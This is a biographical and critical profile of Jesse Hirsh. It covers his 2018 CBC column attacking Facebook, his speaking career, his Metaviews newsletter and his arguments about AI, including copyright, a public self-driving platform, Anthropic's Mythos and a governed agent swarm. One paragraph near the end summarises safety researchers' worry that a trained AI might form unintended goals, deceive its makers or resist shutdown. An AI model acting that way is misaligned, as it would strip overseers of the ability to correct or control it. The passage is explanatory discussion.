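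He told the host, Matt Galloway, that Facebook's security researchers had noticed attempts to manipulate the American election in early 2016 and had tried to warn their superiors. Hirsh said that when Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, went over his bosses' heads, the company turned on him for having looked. He said it then suppressed and denied the problem until it was forced to acknowledge it by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. He was wrong about the timing, because Facebook announced in September 2017 that a Russian organisation had bought about 3,000 advertisements, and the scandal did not break until March 2018.

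Hirsh then explained that Facebook was so reluctant to act because it wanted the status of a common carrier, like a telephone company that isn't responsible for what people say on its lines. The more it policed its content, the more it would resemble a publisher, and governments would have grounds to regulate it. He summed up its position as "basically being guilty but not being responsible". His account describes the company's incentives well, but the legal choice was less stark than he made it sound. Since 1996, American law has let websites remove material without becoming liable as publishers for everything they leave up.

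He was less consistent about what Facebook's leaders knew. Early in the column, he said they had learned of the abuse and hidden it. A few minutes later, asked about the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, he said they "don't have a clue" and had kept their heads in the sand. Perhaps he meant that they knew about Russia and had avoided finding out about everything else, which would still be a serious charge, but a different one from a cover-up.

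His predictions have a mixed record. He expected research on Myanmar to be damning, and it was. United Nations investigators had already called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hatred there, and in 2022 Amnesty International concluded that its algorithms had amplified the hatred. He also warned that if people went on neglecting Facebook, authoritarians would rule and democracy would fail. That warning has no deadline and is too broad to test. He pointed as well to Russian plans for the coming Canadian election. A federal inquiry later found that foreign interference had not changed which party won in 2019 or 2021, and that China was the most active in interfering.

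He recommended regulation and didn't think individual users could do anything, a striking position for a founder of TAO. He was now asking the government to rein in a company and asking a public broadcaster to stop helping it, and he proposed no community-run alternative. His language had changed too. He wrote short sentences that somebody could follow over breakfast, without Taoist paradoxes or laws of media.

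### CBC's objection and his reply

With about a minute left, Hirsh began criticising CBC. He asked why it trusted Facebook, why it required its staff to promote the site, and why it kept up a commercial relationship with a threat to democracy. When Galloway pointed out that other news organisations did the same, Hirsh said he didn't care about them. He added that Facebook had complained every time he discussed it on the show and that CBC had not defended him, although *Metro Morning* had. He ended by saying he hoped he would be back.

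CBC declined to post the column online, saying he had made sweeping statements that were unsubstantiated and in some cases untrue. It denied his claims that it required programmers to promote Facebook, that Facebook complained every time, and that CBC did not defend the right to discuss these issues.

CBC had a point, because Hirsh offered no evidence for any of this on air, and a claim about private complaints needs some. But its denial could be accurate even if much of what he said was true. "Every time" would be false even if Facebook had complained after most of his appearances, and staff can urge listeners to follow a programme on Facebook without being ordered to. CBC's statement, as Maclean's quotes it, does not address the commercial relationship, which was the main thing Hirsh had asked about. CBC could have posted the audio with a correction. Withholding it turned a local radio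 segment into a national story, and listeners put the recording online themselves. Boing Boing (2018), a widely read American blog, reproduced the closing exchange.

Hirsh replied in the Canadaland interview, released six days after the broadcast. The Association for Media Literacy's *The Right Side of History* reports that Facebook's and CBC's conduct had long troubled him. He said he could no longer tolerate the duplicity of a broadcaster that claimed to cherish Canadian values but would not reject a company that threatened them. The association supported him and, somewhat extravagantly, compared the choice facing CBC with Canada's refusal in 1939 to admit the Jewish refugees aboard the *St. Louis*.

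A stronger argument against Hirsh than the one CBC made is that a public broadcaster has a duty to reach people where they are, and in 2018 many Canadians got their news on Facebook. If CBC had left, they would have kept using the site with one fewer reliable source. Hirsh could have answered that CBC's presence gave Facebook credibility it had not earned, but he didn't address this objection in the column.

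Later events moved CBC in his direction, mostly for reasons he had not given. In November 2021 it closed the comments on its Facebook posts after abuse of its journalists there, a decision that Canadaland's *Can Desmond Cole Be Cancelled?* (2021) discussed. In July 2023 it suspended its advertising on Facebook and Instagram during a dispute over a law that would make Meta, Facebook's parent company, pay for news. Meta then blocked Canadian news, and even some music stations lost access. WindsorNewsToday.ca's *Windsor's Country and Mix 96.7 return to Facebook and Instagram* (2024) reports that Meta blocked three local radio stations and their news site, then restored some of the stations months later. Hirsh had been right to question why broadcasters spent years sending their audiences to a company that could cut them off, although the break came over money rather than democracy.

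### Paid speaking

Hirsh was a public speaker before he was a broadcaster. In his biographical note of 2000, he offered talks and workshops "to all sorts of groups and students". Radio later brought him customers. In a testimonial on the National Speakers Bureau page, a client at Health Canada says that seeing him in person had a greater effect than hearing him on the radio. Another client, from a conference on social science research, praises him for being "provocative (as we requested)".

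His talks cover cybersecurity, farming, digital government and AI, and their advertised descriptions are gentler than his journalism. The description of the AI keynote lists greater scale and efficiency along with lost jobs and prejudiced algorithms, and presents AI as an opportunity for the audience to shape. The gentler tone may just be how speakers' bureaus write, and he was presumably more provocative when clients asked for it.

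Hirsh's other work posed a possible conflict of interest. An undated biography from CPA Canada, the national accountants' body, calls him "futurist in residence" at the advertising agency FCB/SIX and says his company advised on the strategic use of social media. It also says he had recently finished his master's degree, so he probably did this work within a few years of the Facebook column. Agencies like FCB/SIX buy advertising on Facebook for their clients. On the day of the column, *Metro Morning* introduced him only as the person who covered technology for the programme. There is no sign that his other work softened what he said, and an attack on Facebook was unlikely to please an advertising agency, but listeners should still have known about the work.

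In January 2015, CBC stopped approving paid appearances by its on-air journalists, after criticism of speeches by several of its best-known presenters. The rule probably did not cover Hirsh, because it applied to employees and he was a freelancer. In 2018 he reminded listeners that he did not work for CBC.

It isn't clear whether the column ended his time on *Metro Morning*. Radio and Podcast's *There is only one Jesse Hirsh*, a listing for an April 2026 interview, says he chose to leave the mainstream media and take up farming in eastern Ontario, at a place he calls the Academy of the Impossible. He still did some broadcasting. His *Media* page lists an undated appearance on CBC's *Daybreak South*, in British Columbia, about radicalisation in rural Canada, and a regular slot as the "techxpert" on MyFM, a group of local radio stations in Ontario.

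## What is Metaviews, and what does he argue there about AI?

Since October 2024, Hirsh has set out his views on AI mainly under the name Metaviews, which he uses for a company, a newsletter and a podcast. Its website describes Metaviews as an "open-source intelligence agency" connected to his farm. Open-source intelligence usually means investigation based on public information, but Hirsh has used the phrase more loosely since his OpenFlows venture in 2000.

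### The company, the newsletter and the podcast

The company, Metaviews Media Management Ltd., sells briefings for organisations, talks, podcast production and custom-built AI research tools. Hirsh also criticises the companies whose models those tools presumably run on. It is hard to establish when he founded the company.

The Metaviews archive dates the first issue of the newsletter *Metaviews: Future of Authority* to 25 October 2024. Two days later, Hirsh announced in another newsletter, Eco Punks Gazette, that Metaviews was "back", so an earlier version must have existed. The issue numbers restarted with the relaunch. In November 2025, Reletter's directory entry, *Metaviews*, counted 251 issues when the latest was no. 249, which leaves no room for an older series. The Gazette had its own numbering and reached no. 48 in January 2025.

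At first Hirsh published nearly every day. The dates in his Substack archive average about one issue every two days between March and November 2025, and one every three days from then until April 2026, when he reached no. 302. Subscriptions are free. In issue *263*, a note to readers from around the end of 2025, he asked them to like, comment and share, because that was how the newsletter survived "short of direct financial contributions". He doesn't seem to publish a subscriber figure. The issues in Substack's lists have between 4 and 17 likes each, which suggests a small audience, though many people read newsletters by email without clicking anything.

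The podcast, *Metaviews to the Future*, had also run before. On 10 January 2025, Hirsh's page on the publishing platform Ghost carried a post headed "Metaviews is back on the air!?" By the end of that month he had reached episode 36, having made twenty episodes in a fortnight to find the technical faults. In the episode *Paulie and Heat*, he asked "the handful of listeners, including my parents" whether they liked episodes without a guest. Its only commercial was an unpaid one he had made for the encrypted messaging app Signal. He then released episodes less often, and episode *68* (2025) came out in June.

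Hirsh may not write every word of the newsletter, although he publishes its arguments under his own name. In Metaviews' *298* (2026), he told readers that he would use a language model "with rougher edges" for that issue, which implies that he normally used a smoother one. He could have been joking, since the text contains slips that language models rarely make, such as "posses" for "possess".

### What "Future of Authority" means

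Hirsh uses "authority" to mean the accepted right to decide and be believed. In his subtitle, he asks who will have that right once people stop trusting the institutions that used to have it. In the newsletter's opening statement, *Contemplating the Future of Authority*, he wrote that authority had once rested on tradition and hierarchy, but that algorithms now framed many decisions and social media rewarded popularity over expertise. He promised to cover eight subjects, starting with whether machines could hold authority, given that AI was already influencing legal rulings and hiring. A year later he was more pessimistic, writing in no. 263 that legitimacy was evaporating "faster than it can be replaced".

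The question is a good one, but Hirsh doesn't always distinguish authority from power. A program that rejects a job application has power over the applicant, who may never accept its right to decide or even know it exists. Someone who can break into a hospital's computers also has power over the hospital, but few people would call that authority. The difference matters for his later argument about Mythos, an AI model that finds weaknesses in software.

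Hirsh presents the newsletter as "an art project as much as it is analysis", meant to detect changes before they become policy. He mentions the tradition of the artist as antennae, a phrase from the poet Ezra Pound that McLuhan liked to quote. He has also said Metaviews does not practise journalism. In Metaviews' *Open Source Intelligence*, he contrasted his approach with that of Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using public evidence such as satellite images and social media posts. Bellingcat regards this work as the next stage of journalism. Hirsh called the work important, but doubted that Bellingcat could stay ethical in an economy that sells attention to advertisers.

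Bellingcat can fairly answer that journalism's habits of checking evidence and correcting mistakes are what make an investigation believable. Leaving journalism also doesn't free Metaviews from the attention economy, since Hirsh asks for likes and shares for the same reason other publishers do.

### Copyright, cars and the commons

Hirsh's interest in common ownership has carried over into his writing on AI. "Can AI Kill Copyright?" (no. 212, 3 July 2025) is subtitled "And what can we do to help?", so he evidently hoped it could. That fits his case against intellectual property in 2000. But AI companies might gain most if copyright disappeared, since they already have the computers and could train on everyone's work without paying. Hirsh gave a similar warning in 2000 about investors in free software. Artists could add that copyright is one of the few legal claims they have against a company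 whose model imitates them.

He described a commons for self-driving cars in more detail. Metaviews' *269*, from January 2026, responds to President Trump's statement that the United States didn't need its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Canada assembled 1.31 million light vehicles in 2024, all for foreign companies such as Ford and Toyota. Hirsh argued that the value of a car was moving into its software and data, so a country that owned no part of the software didn't own its car industry, however many cars it built.

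His remedy was a public platform of open designs, software and standards that any manufacturer could use without paying a gatekeeper. Governments would create the first market by requiring a growing share of their own fleets, such as snowploughs and service trucks, to be compatible with it. He also thought the platform could be useful in trade talks. Canada had imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and China had retaliated against Canadian canola and pork. Hirsh thought that lifting the tariff without a plan would be surrender, but that Canada could reasonably lift it while building its own platform. That same month, Canada agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for relief on canola.

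A reader who liked the idea asked who would certify the vehicles and be liable for them, and how Canada would handle American retaliation, retrain workers and continue the project after a change of government. Hirsh seems to have written "The Algorithm Is the Road" (Metaviews no. 270, 2026) partly in reply. He proposed that regulators certify systems instead of companies, approve each one for particular speeds, places and conditions, and require open reporting of incidents. Foreign manufacturers could join by meeting the standards, which would weaken any complaint of discrimination. Hobbyists could experiment in a separate mode with safety limits. He said little about retraining. On political durability, he answered that people who take part in a system come to understand and trust it.

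The title expresses his main analogy, between self-driving software and roads. He sees the software as a way of coordinating vehicles, so he thinks it should be public and shared, as roads are. As a warning, he cites the Avro Arrow, an advanced Canadian fighter aircraft that the government cancelled in 1959. Hirsh says it failed because it was "alone", with no wider industry around it. That is partly right, since no foreign air force would buy it, but the Arrow was also very expensive, and missiles were starting to replace the bombers it was designed to shoot down. Hirsh doesn't give a cost for the car platform in either Metaviews issue.

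The plan is vaguest on liability. Hirsh wants it to rest with "certified operators and stacks", a stack being the layers of software and hardware that drive the car. But a stack can't pay damages, so a court will still need to find a person or company responsible, even though a crash may result from how one firm's sensors, another's braking software and a volunteer's latest update interact. Hirsh models the platform on the internet, where failures do less harm because a computer can resend a lost message. His example of open-source success, comma.ai's openpilot, is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive human at the wheel, so it doesn't show that a community can build a self-driving car.

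Still, this is his most practical writing on AI. It also qualifies his hostility to centralised power, because the commons would depend on a national certification scheme and a great deal of government purchasing. Experts would have to decide whether the brakes were safe, although he complained in no. 270 that Canada leaves policy to experts who serve politicians.

### Mythos and the new regime

In April 2026, in Metaviews' *297*, "Hormuz Closes, Mythos Opens", Hirsh presented two events as the end of one regime and the beginning of another. A crisis over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the world's oil, seemed to be easing, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had just revealed Mythos. Anthropic was sharing it with selected organisations through a security partnership called Project Glasswing. In his account, the old regime had governed by controlling flows of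 oil, goods and information, while the new one would govern through its ability to find hidden faults in software and decide who got to fix them.

He reasoned that Mythos could read an entire codebase and find chains of weaknesses that human testers would miss. He argued that competitors such as Microsoft, Google and Apple had joined Glasswing because none of them could see enough alone. A high price would keep this ability scarce, and the scarcity was part of what gave its holders authority. Large institutions would therefore have their systems constantly monitored and repaired, while most people kept using old devices and postponing updates. Cybersecurity would become "a feature of class". He compared the result to apartheid, with people separated by cost and competence instead of by law.

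Hirsh's argument moves too quickly from finding flaws to governing. The Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on, was also a member of Glasswing. When its developers fix a flaw, everyone can get the fix, including people who could never afford Mythos. The people left exposed are mostly those who don't install updates or whose old devices no longer receive them. Hirsh is right that this is a serious inequality, but automatic updates and longer manufacturer support would reduce it more than access to the model would.

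Once a flaw is found, the software's maintainers also have to write, test and distribute a fix. If models find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, Hirsh would be right to fear a mass of known but unfixed flaws, but the cause would be maintainers' limited capacity more than an elite's decision about what gets fixed.

His other example is also a problem for his argument, because if a blockage in a narrow stretch of sea can set off a world economic crisis, control of territory and oil still matters a great deal. AI depends on physical resources as well. A 2026 edition of *Pressure Systems*, the recurring report that now leads the Metaviews website, lists computing's consumption of resources among AI's main harms, with farming communities and workers in poorer countries suffering the effects.

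A reader wrote in to say she hadn't understood no. 297, and Hirsh tried again the next day in no. 298. He was clearer this time, and less sure that a stable new regime exists. He expected OpenAI to match Mythos within weeks and Chinese companies to do so within a month or two. If he was right, the scarcity on which he had based the new authority would be brief. A two-month lead would give the richest customers much less power than a monopoly, though he could answer that they will always have the newest model, and he did write in no. 297 that the rest "inherit the lag".

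In No. 298, Hirsh also considers the government's side. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, had treated Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain. Hirsh thought this was logical from the state's point of view, because a private company was offering any paying customer a power that governments had largely kept for their intelligence agencies. But he didn't conclude that the state should have that power instead. He hoped people would use the same models for resistance, since the models had learned from a long human history of struggles for freedom, though he gave no example of anyone doing so.

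### Does he fear the machines or their owners?

In Hirsh's account of Mythos, the danger comes mostly from the companies that have the model, the institutions that can afford it and the governments that want it. The same concern appears in an undated edition of Pressure Systems on the Metaviews site, which reports that police officers are facing charges for using Flock, a network of cameras that read licence plates, to target individuals. In an interview for Tech with Newton's *The Future of Tech May Not Be What You Think*, Hirsh said that information technology had become a tool of control, and described communities of independent hackers as a defence against centralised authority.

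The programme's summary also connects AI with mass layoffs, but its examples, Twitter and Meta, are poor ones. Elon Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's staff in early November 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When Meta announced its first round of layoffs a few days later, Mark Zuckerberg said he had hired too many people during the pandemic.

Hirsh did raise loss of control in no. 298, where he wrote that the tools were changing so fast that "the concept of control is arguably irrelevant", and that the wealthy were deploying systems they didn't understand. Two weeks later he called an issue "Howl at AI", with the subtitle "The Acceleration of Complexity". He attributed the loss of control to speed and ignorance, and didn't describe an AI system with its own aims that works against the people trying to correct it.

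Many AI safety researchers consider that danger more serious. They argue that training may give a capable system goals its makers never intended, and that it could then deceive them or resist being shut down, even if the makers meant well. If they are right, changing who owns AI would not be enough, and sharing it widely might make matters worse, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Hirsh could reply that companies racing for revenue are most likely to release something they can't control. The two fears are compatible, but they lead to different policies, and his commons addresses only the one about ownership.

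### Which decisions should people keep?

Hirsh has a talk on this question, which *Speaking* lists as "The Human in the Loop", along with another on governing autonomous systems "before they govern you". According to the description on his website, the talk offers leaders a way to map who has the authority to decide what, design oversight and settle who is accountable before something goes wrong. The description doesn't list decisions that should always stay with people.

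His most specific answer is in Metaviews 288, "The Ecology of Intelligence", from early 2026. Hirsh had been building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and wanted a whole community to use them together in what he called a "governed swarm". Each member would have a personal agent that knew their preferences and permissions. This agent would work with specialised agents that gathered information, analysed it, debated it or wrote reports.

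He divided authority over the swarm by function. Operational authority keeps the system running. Epistemic authority, the right to decide "what knowledge matters", belongs to human judgment. Participatory authority lets members explore and contribute without destabilising the rest. Without such rules, he warned, errors would spread faster than people could correct them. His car proposal would let software drive, provided that people set the rules and somebody answered for the result, which suggests that he doesn't insist on a human making every dangerous decision.

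A rule that humans decide what matters is hard to apply when software gathers and summarises the material. An editor who sees ten items chosen by an agent can pick the best of them, but can't judge the thousands the agent left out. Hirsh studied this problem as algorithmic media, but no. 288 doesn't address it. He also wrote that members would not need to understand the whole architecture, which is odd given that he calls literacy "a form of survival" and objects to rich people deploying systems they don't understand.

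Metaviews is also the swarm's steward. It takes responsibility for the system and is supposed to be accountable to its community, though Hirsh doesn't explain how members could overrule or replace it. The Media Collective had collapsed because it lacked that kind of procedure. The stakes are much lower here, because in early 2026 the swarm appeared in a Signal group chat. Hirsh ends the issue by asking "Who governs intelligence?", and he seems to govern this small system himself.

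### The farm and his current work

No. 288 compares the swarm to a farm, where plants, microbes, animals and people respond to one another. Hirsh works from a farm in eastern Ontario with a fibre-optic internet connection, and says the return to the land has been part of Metaviews for about a decade. He calls the farm a "knowledge farm", where ideas about technology have to hold up against soil, weather and animals. On his website he describes farming as the most honest test of what AI can and can't optimise.

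A farm is certainly a hard test for a robot or a sensor, but it is less useful for judging software that writes code, and it can't show whether AI companies have too much power. Hirsh seems to have published no measurements from his own experiments, so for now the farm gives him experience and comparisons more than evidence.

It has also given him a new audience. In June 2026 his website was promoting *The Future Herd*, a podcast and leadership forum he hosts for farmers, policymakers and technologists. *The Future Herd* appears to be his main current project outside the newsletter.

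On 5 February 2025, Hirsh announced the launch of Red-Tory, a podcast with Allan Gregg, a veteran Canadian pollster whom he called a friend and in many ways a mentor. A Red Tory is a Canadian conservative who values community and public institutions. Hirsh wanted a partner so that one of them could play the radical and the other the straight man, and he described *Metaviews to the Future* as a warm-up for the podcast. Red-Tory is probably dormant now. The descriptions of his current work on his website no longer mention it, though they include praise from an unnamed chairman of Harris/Decima, a polling company that Gregg once chaired.

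It is also hard to confirm whether he is still teaching in late 2026. In December 2025, McMaster University still listed him among the contract and sessional faculty of its Master of Public Policy programme, with a focus on automated media, privacy and the governance of AI. Sessional teachers are usually hired one term at a time, and a staff page may still list them after they have left.
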